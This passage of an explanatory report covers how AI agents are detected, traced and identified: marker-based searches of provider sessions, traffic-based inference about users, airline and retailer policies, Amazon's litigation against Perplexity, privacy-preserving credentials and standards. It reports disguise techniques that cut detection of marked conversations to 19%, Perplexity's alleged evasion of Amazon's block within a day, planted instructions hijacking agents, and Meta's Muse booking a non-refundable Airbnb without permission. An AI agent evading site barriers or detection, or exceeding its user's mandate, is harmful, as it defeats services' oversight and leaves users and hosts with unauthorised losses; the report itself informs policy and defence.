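| Security agent's sessions | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% |

The conversations were synthetic, and the security agent attacked practice websites that the researchers had built. The classifier's error rate is based on only 150 unmarked sessions, so each false match changes it by about 0.7 percentage points. The marked web pages and security sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have helped the classifier find more properties in them.

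The search is less reliable if the operator tries to defeat it. The strongest attempt to disguise the properties reduced the share of marked material that the search found by 3 percentage points for web pages and by 77 points, to 19%, for conversations. A search that finds nothing therefore doesn't clear anyone, particularly if the agent mainly talks to people. However, the disguise can also damage the information that the agent needs. In separate tests with more markers, the security agent solved 17% of its tasks instead of 39%.

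### Accusing the wrong account

As with flags for rare violations, false matches can far outnumber correct ones. If a provider handled 10,000 sessions during the window, and they matched as often as the web pages in the test, the rule requiring four of five properties would wrongly match about 1,060 sessions. The rule requiring six of seven would wrongly match about 23, but it would miss almost a quarter of the marked sessions.

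Asking more providers produces more false matches. If the authorised body asks five providers and the agent uses only one of them, any matches from the other four are false. A second search with newly chosen properties would shorten the list of matches if the agent is still active, but perhaps by less than expected, because a session that resembled the marked one by chance may do so again.

The exact codes have a different weakness. If the support team pastes the marked message into a chatbot within the time window to ask for help with the strange visitor, the provider's search will find the team's own account. The match is correct because the code is in that session, but the team isn't running the agent.

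A match can also identify the right account but not the person responsible, for instance if someone stole the key, a reseller owns the account, or a planted instruction took control of the agent. Chocron and colleagues want each match reviewed by the provider's abuse team or through a legal process before anyone acts on it, with stricter thresholds where a mistake would do more harm. They would also allow only authorised bodies to request searches, and would record every request.

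### What the same signals reveal about users

A network observer who can recognise an agent can also learn about the person using it. Pouryousef and colleagues used a classifier to sort users' prompts into six categories, such as summaries, computer code and mathematics, based only on the size and timing of the encrypted answers. It was right 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Their headline result is a higher average of 76.7%. Earlier studies that they cite inferred conversation topics from encrypted traffic and reconstructed parts of the text.

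The leak extends to groups of agents. In another test, Pouryousef and colleagues had several agents work together on ten kinds of task, including medical questions and contract analysis. Traffic from a single agent was enough to identify the kind of task in 66.5% to 78% of cases, depending on how the agents were organised. A competitor who could observe a law firm's network might learn, without reading any documents, that the firm was reviewing contracts.

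The agents a person uses over time can suggest their occupation. Zhang and colleagues sorted occupations into 12 groups and guessed three groups for each user. Random guesses would include the right group 25% of the time. Their guesses included it for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where language models are especially useful, and for 58.9% of simulated users across all occupations. For 49 real people, the figure was 69.1%. These people reported which agents they preferred, so this part of the study tested how much a list of someone's agents can reveal, but not the whole process of inferring occupation from recorded traffic.

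Websites that watch for agents collect sensitive data, because the mouse movements and typing that distinguish agents from people also distinguish people from each other. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 users in which people lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a browsing session. A site that only needs to detect agents could delete these records once it has classified a visitor, keeping at most the result.

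Planted markers can also identify innocent readers. If somebody put one on a page about a rare disease, a provider's search could reveal the account of a patient whose assistant had read the page for her. Chocron and colleagues have the provider run the search itself, so the authorised body doesn't receive unrelated sessions. The provider still has to examine the sessions of every customer who was active in the window, nearly all of whom will be unconnected to the incident.

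Providers can reduce the information that encrypted traffic leaks by making the size and timing of their messages more uniform, although this adds some delay and uses some extra data. More uniform traffic protects users from anyone watching the network, but it also makes it harder for a company's own security team to recognise an unsanctioned agent from its traffic.

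## Who may require agents to identify themselves

A service that has to guess which visitors are agents will sometimes block a person, or admit an agent it wanted to keep out. It could instead require agents to identify themselves and refuse any that don't. In September 2026, Amazon complained that Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, browsed its store without identifying itself. Meta declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse, and Amazon began blocking the agent on 20 September, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

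Amazon evidently recognised Muse by means other than self-identification, so a service can refuse some agents without their cooperation. But identification would make refusal easier and more reliable, so any developer who expects a refusal has a reason to resist identification.

The word "identify" also covers very different demands. A service may want to know only that a visitor is an agent, or also which firm operates it, or even which person it is acting for. Each additional detail helps prevent fraud but reduces privacy.

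### How airlines and shops treat agents

United Airlines announced on 11 November 2026 that it would restrict unauthorised third-party agents on its website and app, and in bookings made through travel agencies. Customers may still plan a trip with AI, but a person must complete checkout and check-in. Colhoun, in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*, adds that United reserves the right to cancel, without notice, later bookings managed by an agent. Travel agencies may use their own AI tools with United's permission, but Colhoun reports that United had no such agreements.

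United says that customers who share their logins with an agent expose sensitive information and risk unintended purchases. Giving the agent a separate credential would largely remove the need to share a login. United also points out that passengers must declare at check-in that their bags contain nothing banned. An agent's credential can't replace that declaration if the rules require passengers to make it themselves.

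United probably has financial reasons too. Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, thinks the airline wants to avoid another powerful intermediary and the cost of a surge in automated searches. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said the day before the announcement that he didn't "want to create another middleman", an objection that would apply even to an agent with perfect credentials.

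Other companies have chosen differently:

| Company | Policy towards agents | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| United | Blocks third-party personal agents without its permission | A person completes the booking |
| Delta | Lets agents book through customers' authenticated accounts | Customers oversee and authorise the transactions |
| Southwest | Offers its flights through ChatGPT | The customer uses that app |
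| Amazon | Blocks agents it considers unauthorised, such as Muse | Operators act openly and accept Amazon's decision |

Biometric Update's *Indicio*, which covers a webinar by a company that sells digital credentials, reports that Delta holds customers responsible for what agents do in their accounts. This policy admits a small developer's agent as easily as Meta's, but Delta must work out from a login whether the customer or a thief is behind the booking.

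Walmart has partnered with Muse, and Expedia and Booking are working with OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*. These arrangements favour large AI companies, because an airline or shop is unlikely to negotiate with every developer who has written an agent.

The bans may not affect many people yet. Engadget reports that agents placed 500 food orders and booked four rides through Uber in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million trips and deliveries.

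### Fraud, tracking and control

Indicio uses an invented traveller, Sarah, to argue that agents should identify themselves. Sarah gives a household assistant her frequent-flyer login so that it can watch fares, and the agent later redeems 120,000 of her miles. The airline can't tell whether her husband asked the agent about a flight or someone hijacked the account. If the airline bans all agents, it also loses Sarah's legitimate bookings. With a verifiable credential from Sarah, the airline could check that she had authorised this agent, and she could withdraw that authority without closing her account.

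Indicio sells this kind of system, but its example is fair. The airline needs proof of Sarah's authorisation more than it needs the agent's name. A permanent key for the agent would have looked the same whether Sarah, her husband or an intruder gave the order. The key would also let an airline, a hotel and a car-hire firm combine their records of where she travels.

The operator of a central register may also see every booking and charge for every check, and a failure of the register may stop every agent that depends on it. Biometric Update reports that the World Bank's Eichholtzer nevertheless advised government services to accept only verifiable agents and keep a register of trusted ones. She also wanted them to keep a non-digital route for people who can't or don't want to use agents, though this does little for a developer whom the register excludes.

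Identification does not require registration. With Web Bot Auth, a small developer can prove who it is without asking a central body for permission, though a site may still refuse it because it is unfamiliar.

The objection about control is harder to answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, joined Mozilla, EleutherAI and two other organisations in a brief supporting Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that shops on Amazon. The Foundation argued that Comet's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon's servers. If so, Amazon is partly demanding to decide which software its customers may use. Perplexity accused Amazon of wanting customers to see its advertising, which an agent ignores.

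Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson replied that delivery apps don't take orders for restaurants that have declined to participate, and that shopping agents should respect the same choice by retailers. The comparison fits Comet less well than it fits a company that takes orders through its own service, because Comet runs on the customer's computer and works in the customer's own account.

Browsers already send their name and version with every request, so it seems reasonable to ask an agent to disclose that it is an agent. Requiring it to identify its user is a much larger demand, and a site that only displays prices has little reason to make it. The case for requiring the user's identity is stronger when the agent spends money or changes an account, because someone else may bear the loss.

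### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier to Perplexity's Comet on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop and accused it of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" (Kaba 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

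In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the court found that Amazon would probably prove that Perplexity had accessed password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. The customers had asked for the agent's help, but on this view their consent wasn't enough.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, lifted the ban on 4 August. It relied on how Comet works:

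1. The user gives the agent a task in the browser on her computer.
2. The browser exchanges data with Amazon, and the agent takes screenshots of the page.
3. The agent sends the screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next.

According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Amazon argued that Perplexity's instructions to the agent made the agent's actions Perplexity's own. The Ninth Circuit judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon and that the agent "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory could have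 exposed ordinary users to prosecution.

The court decided who was probably accessing the service, and limited its decision to the laws and facts before it. It did not hold that a user's consent overrides a service's refusal, and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service with users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users.

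IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon's terms address people who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". The commentary, written before the appeal ruling, argues that an agent's failure to identify itself is at most a breach of those terms, and that a breach of contract alone can't count as hacking under the Supreme Court's *Van Buren* decision.

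A customer's consent therefore gives her agent a mandate but not Amazon's service permission. For now, the ruling makes it hard to win a federal hacking claim in the western states against a company whose product is designed like Comet. Amazon can still block the agent or try to enforce its contract with the customer.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

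At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim might avoid the appeal ruling, because employees testing the agent for Perplexity are not ordinary customers. On 1 December the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the agent on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The surviving claims could succeed if Amazon proves its facts, which it has not yet done.

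### Credentials that reveal less

A service can sometimes get the assurance it needs without learning everything about the agent or its user. Indicio proposes that a user's agent disclose only the data a task requires and keep a separate connection with each business, so that businesses couldn't link one connection to another.

Selective disclosure can work with ordinary hashes. The issuer of Sarah's credential combines each fact *f*<sub>*i*</sub> with a random number *r*<sub>*i*</sub> and computes

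*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = H(*r*<sub>*i*</sub> ∥ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>).

The issuer then signs the list of hashes. To prove that Sarah is a member of the airline's loyalty programme, the agent reveals that fact and its random number. The airline recomputes the hash and finds it in the signed list, but can't read the other facts. But the list and signature are the same each time, so two businesses that compare them can tell they served the same customer. The issuer can prevent this by supplying a batch of single-use credentials, each with fresh random numbers.

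A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that a condition holds. Suppose Sarah has authorised her agent to spend up to $600 and the fare is $450. The agent can prove that a trusted issuer signed a limit of at least $450 without revealing the limit. Besides protecting her privacy, this prevents the seller from setting its price to match her limit, as the merchant did with the $80 camera.

Credentials can also carry a different identifier for each service. If *k* is Sarah's secret key and *s* is the name of a service, her software could compute the identifier as HMAC(*k*, *s*). The airline would recognise her agent when it returned, but the hotel would receive a different identifier. The issuer has to ensure that each user has only one key. Otherwise, a user whom the airline had banned could choose a new key and return under a new identifier.

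Each method makes it harder to trace abuse or withdraw a credential:

| Design | Cost for tracing | Cost for revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Selective disclosure | The service may need the issuer's help to find the person | The issuer has to cancel every unused copy in a batch |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The service knows that someone qualified, but not who | The agent also has to prove that its credential isn't on the withdrawn list |
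| Different identifier for each service | Services can't combine their evidence about one agent | A ban at one service doesn't carry over to others |

Ordinary status lists can undo the privacy protection. If the agent shows each service the same position in the list, that position identifies it as well as a name would. The agent can instead prove that its credential is still valid without revealing its position, but this requires recent data from the issuer and more computation.

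An issuer can restore tracing by putting in each proof an encrypted identity that only a designated body could decrypt after a complaint. This would help an airline pursue a fraudulent booking without letting it track honest customers. But the designated body could identify every user, so users would have to trust its rules and security.

How much these designs help depends on the task. An airline needs the passenger's name anyway, so separate identifiers won't stop the airline and a hotel from matching their records. A traffic fingerprint or a payment card could also link visits that the credentials keep separate. These designs are more useful for a site that only needs to know that an agent has a responsible operator and permission to read its pages.

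Indicio says that Sarah could revoke her agent's authority instantly, but as with any withdrawn mandate, this protects her only once the airline checks.

### Official standards and plans

A standard describes how to do something, and a company normally has to follow it only when a law, a regulator or a contract says so. Most official work on agent identity hasn't produced a standard yet.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper through its cybersecurity centre in February 2026 and asked for comments. It received about 650 responses by email, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, and later published a summary. Respondents disagreed about whether agents need entirely new standards, but more of them favoured developing existing ones.

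NIST now wants to set baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who delegated authority to them. It has decided to include both consumer and company agents. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its identity programme, warned that policies must also avoid tiring people with requests for consent. NIST's concept paper imposes no duties, and Otsuka and colleagues note that it doesn't explain how to implement its ideas.

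The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with 194 member states, launched a focus group on trust and identity for people and agents on 9 July 2026. Biometric Update reports that 54 governments backed it and more than 400 participants joined. Participation is free and doesn't require ITU membership, so small developers can take part. The group can't issue binding standards, but it passes its reports to an ITU study group or to other standards bodies. It has scheduled meetings in Geneva and Dubai for 2027.

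China has gone further towards a common system. It has announced a seven-part national standard for connecting agents, with a unified framework for managing their identities, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. Chinese national standards can be mandatory or recommended, and the article doesn't specify which kind this is. A unified framework could make it easier to revoke an agent's identity everywhere, but it would also give whoever runs it considerable power over which agents can operate. The same article mentions that Estonia plans to assign digital identities to agents, but gives no details.

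| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Binding law | Transparency towards people about AI systems and their output |
| EU digital identity rules (eIDAS 2.0) | Binding law | Identity wallets, designed for citizens |
| NIST concept paper | Consultation | Identity and authorisation of agents |
| ITU focus group | Work before standards | Identity, authority and accountability of agents |
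| China's interconnection standard | National standard | Connections between agents and their identities |
| Estonia's plan | Proposal | Digital identities for agents |

The two EU laws are binding, but neither requires an agent to identify itself to every website it visits. Otsuka and colleagues found no federal AI identity law in the United States. Website operators there who require identification usually rely on their own terms and their ability to block visitors.

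### Who is liable

Without a general liability law for agents, liability depends on older rules and on contracts. Biometric Update's article on Indicio describes internal chats in which Meta employees testing Muse complained that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission. Meta called this and other reported faults "isolated incidents". This is a simple example of an agent exceeding its mandate, and the loss could fall on the user, the host, the card company or Meta.

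The booking might still bind the user under the doctrine of apparent authority. She could then try to recover the money from Meta, but her chances would depend on Meta's terms and the law where she lives.

In the United States, credit card rules currently provide the protection against fraudulent purchases by agents, according to Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates. Those rules limit a cardholder's liability when someone uses her card without actual, implied or apparent authority. A thief's agent would fit that description fairly well. It is less clear whether the rules apply when a customer gives her own agent the card and it buys the wrong thing. If a court treated the agent as her tool, as the Ninth Circuit did for computer access, it might regard the purchase as hers. The Ninth Circuit expressly didn't decide whether such a purchase would be the customer's.

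Companies can settle part of the matter by contract. Delta holds its customers responsible for overseeing their agents' transactions, much as OpenAI does in its Daybreak terms. Such a clause allocates a loss between the parties, but it doesn't stop an outsider, such as the owner of a server that an agent scanned without permission, from bringing a claim.

The American Arbitration Association and a group of companies including Google and IBM have proposed the Legal Context Protocol, which would let an agent find and verify the terms of a transaction, the governing law and how disputes will be handled. This would give the Airbnb host and the user clearer evidence of what each had accepted. The protocol can't make someone liable who hasn't agreed to its terms. Rinearson expects trust in agents will eventually need regulation as well.
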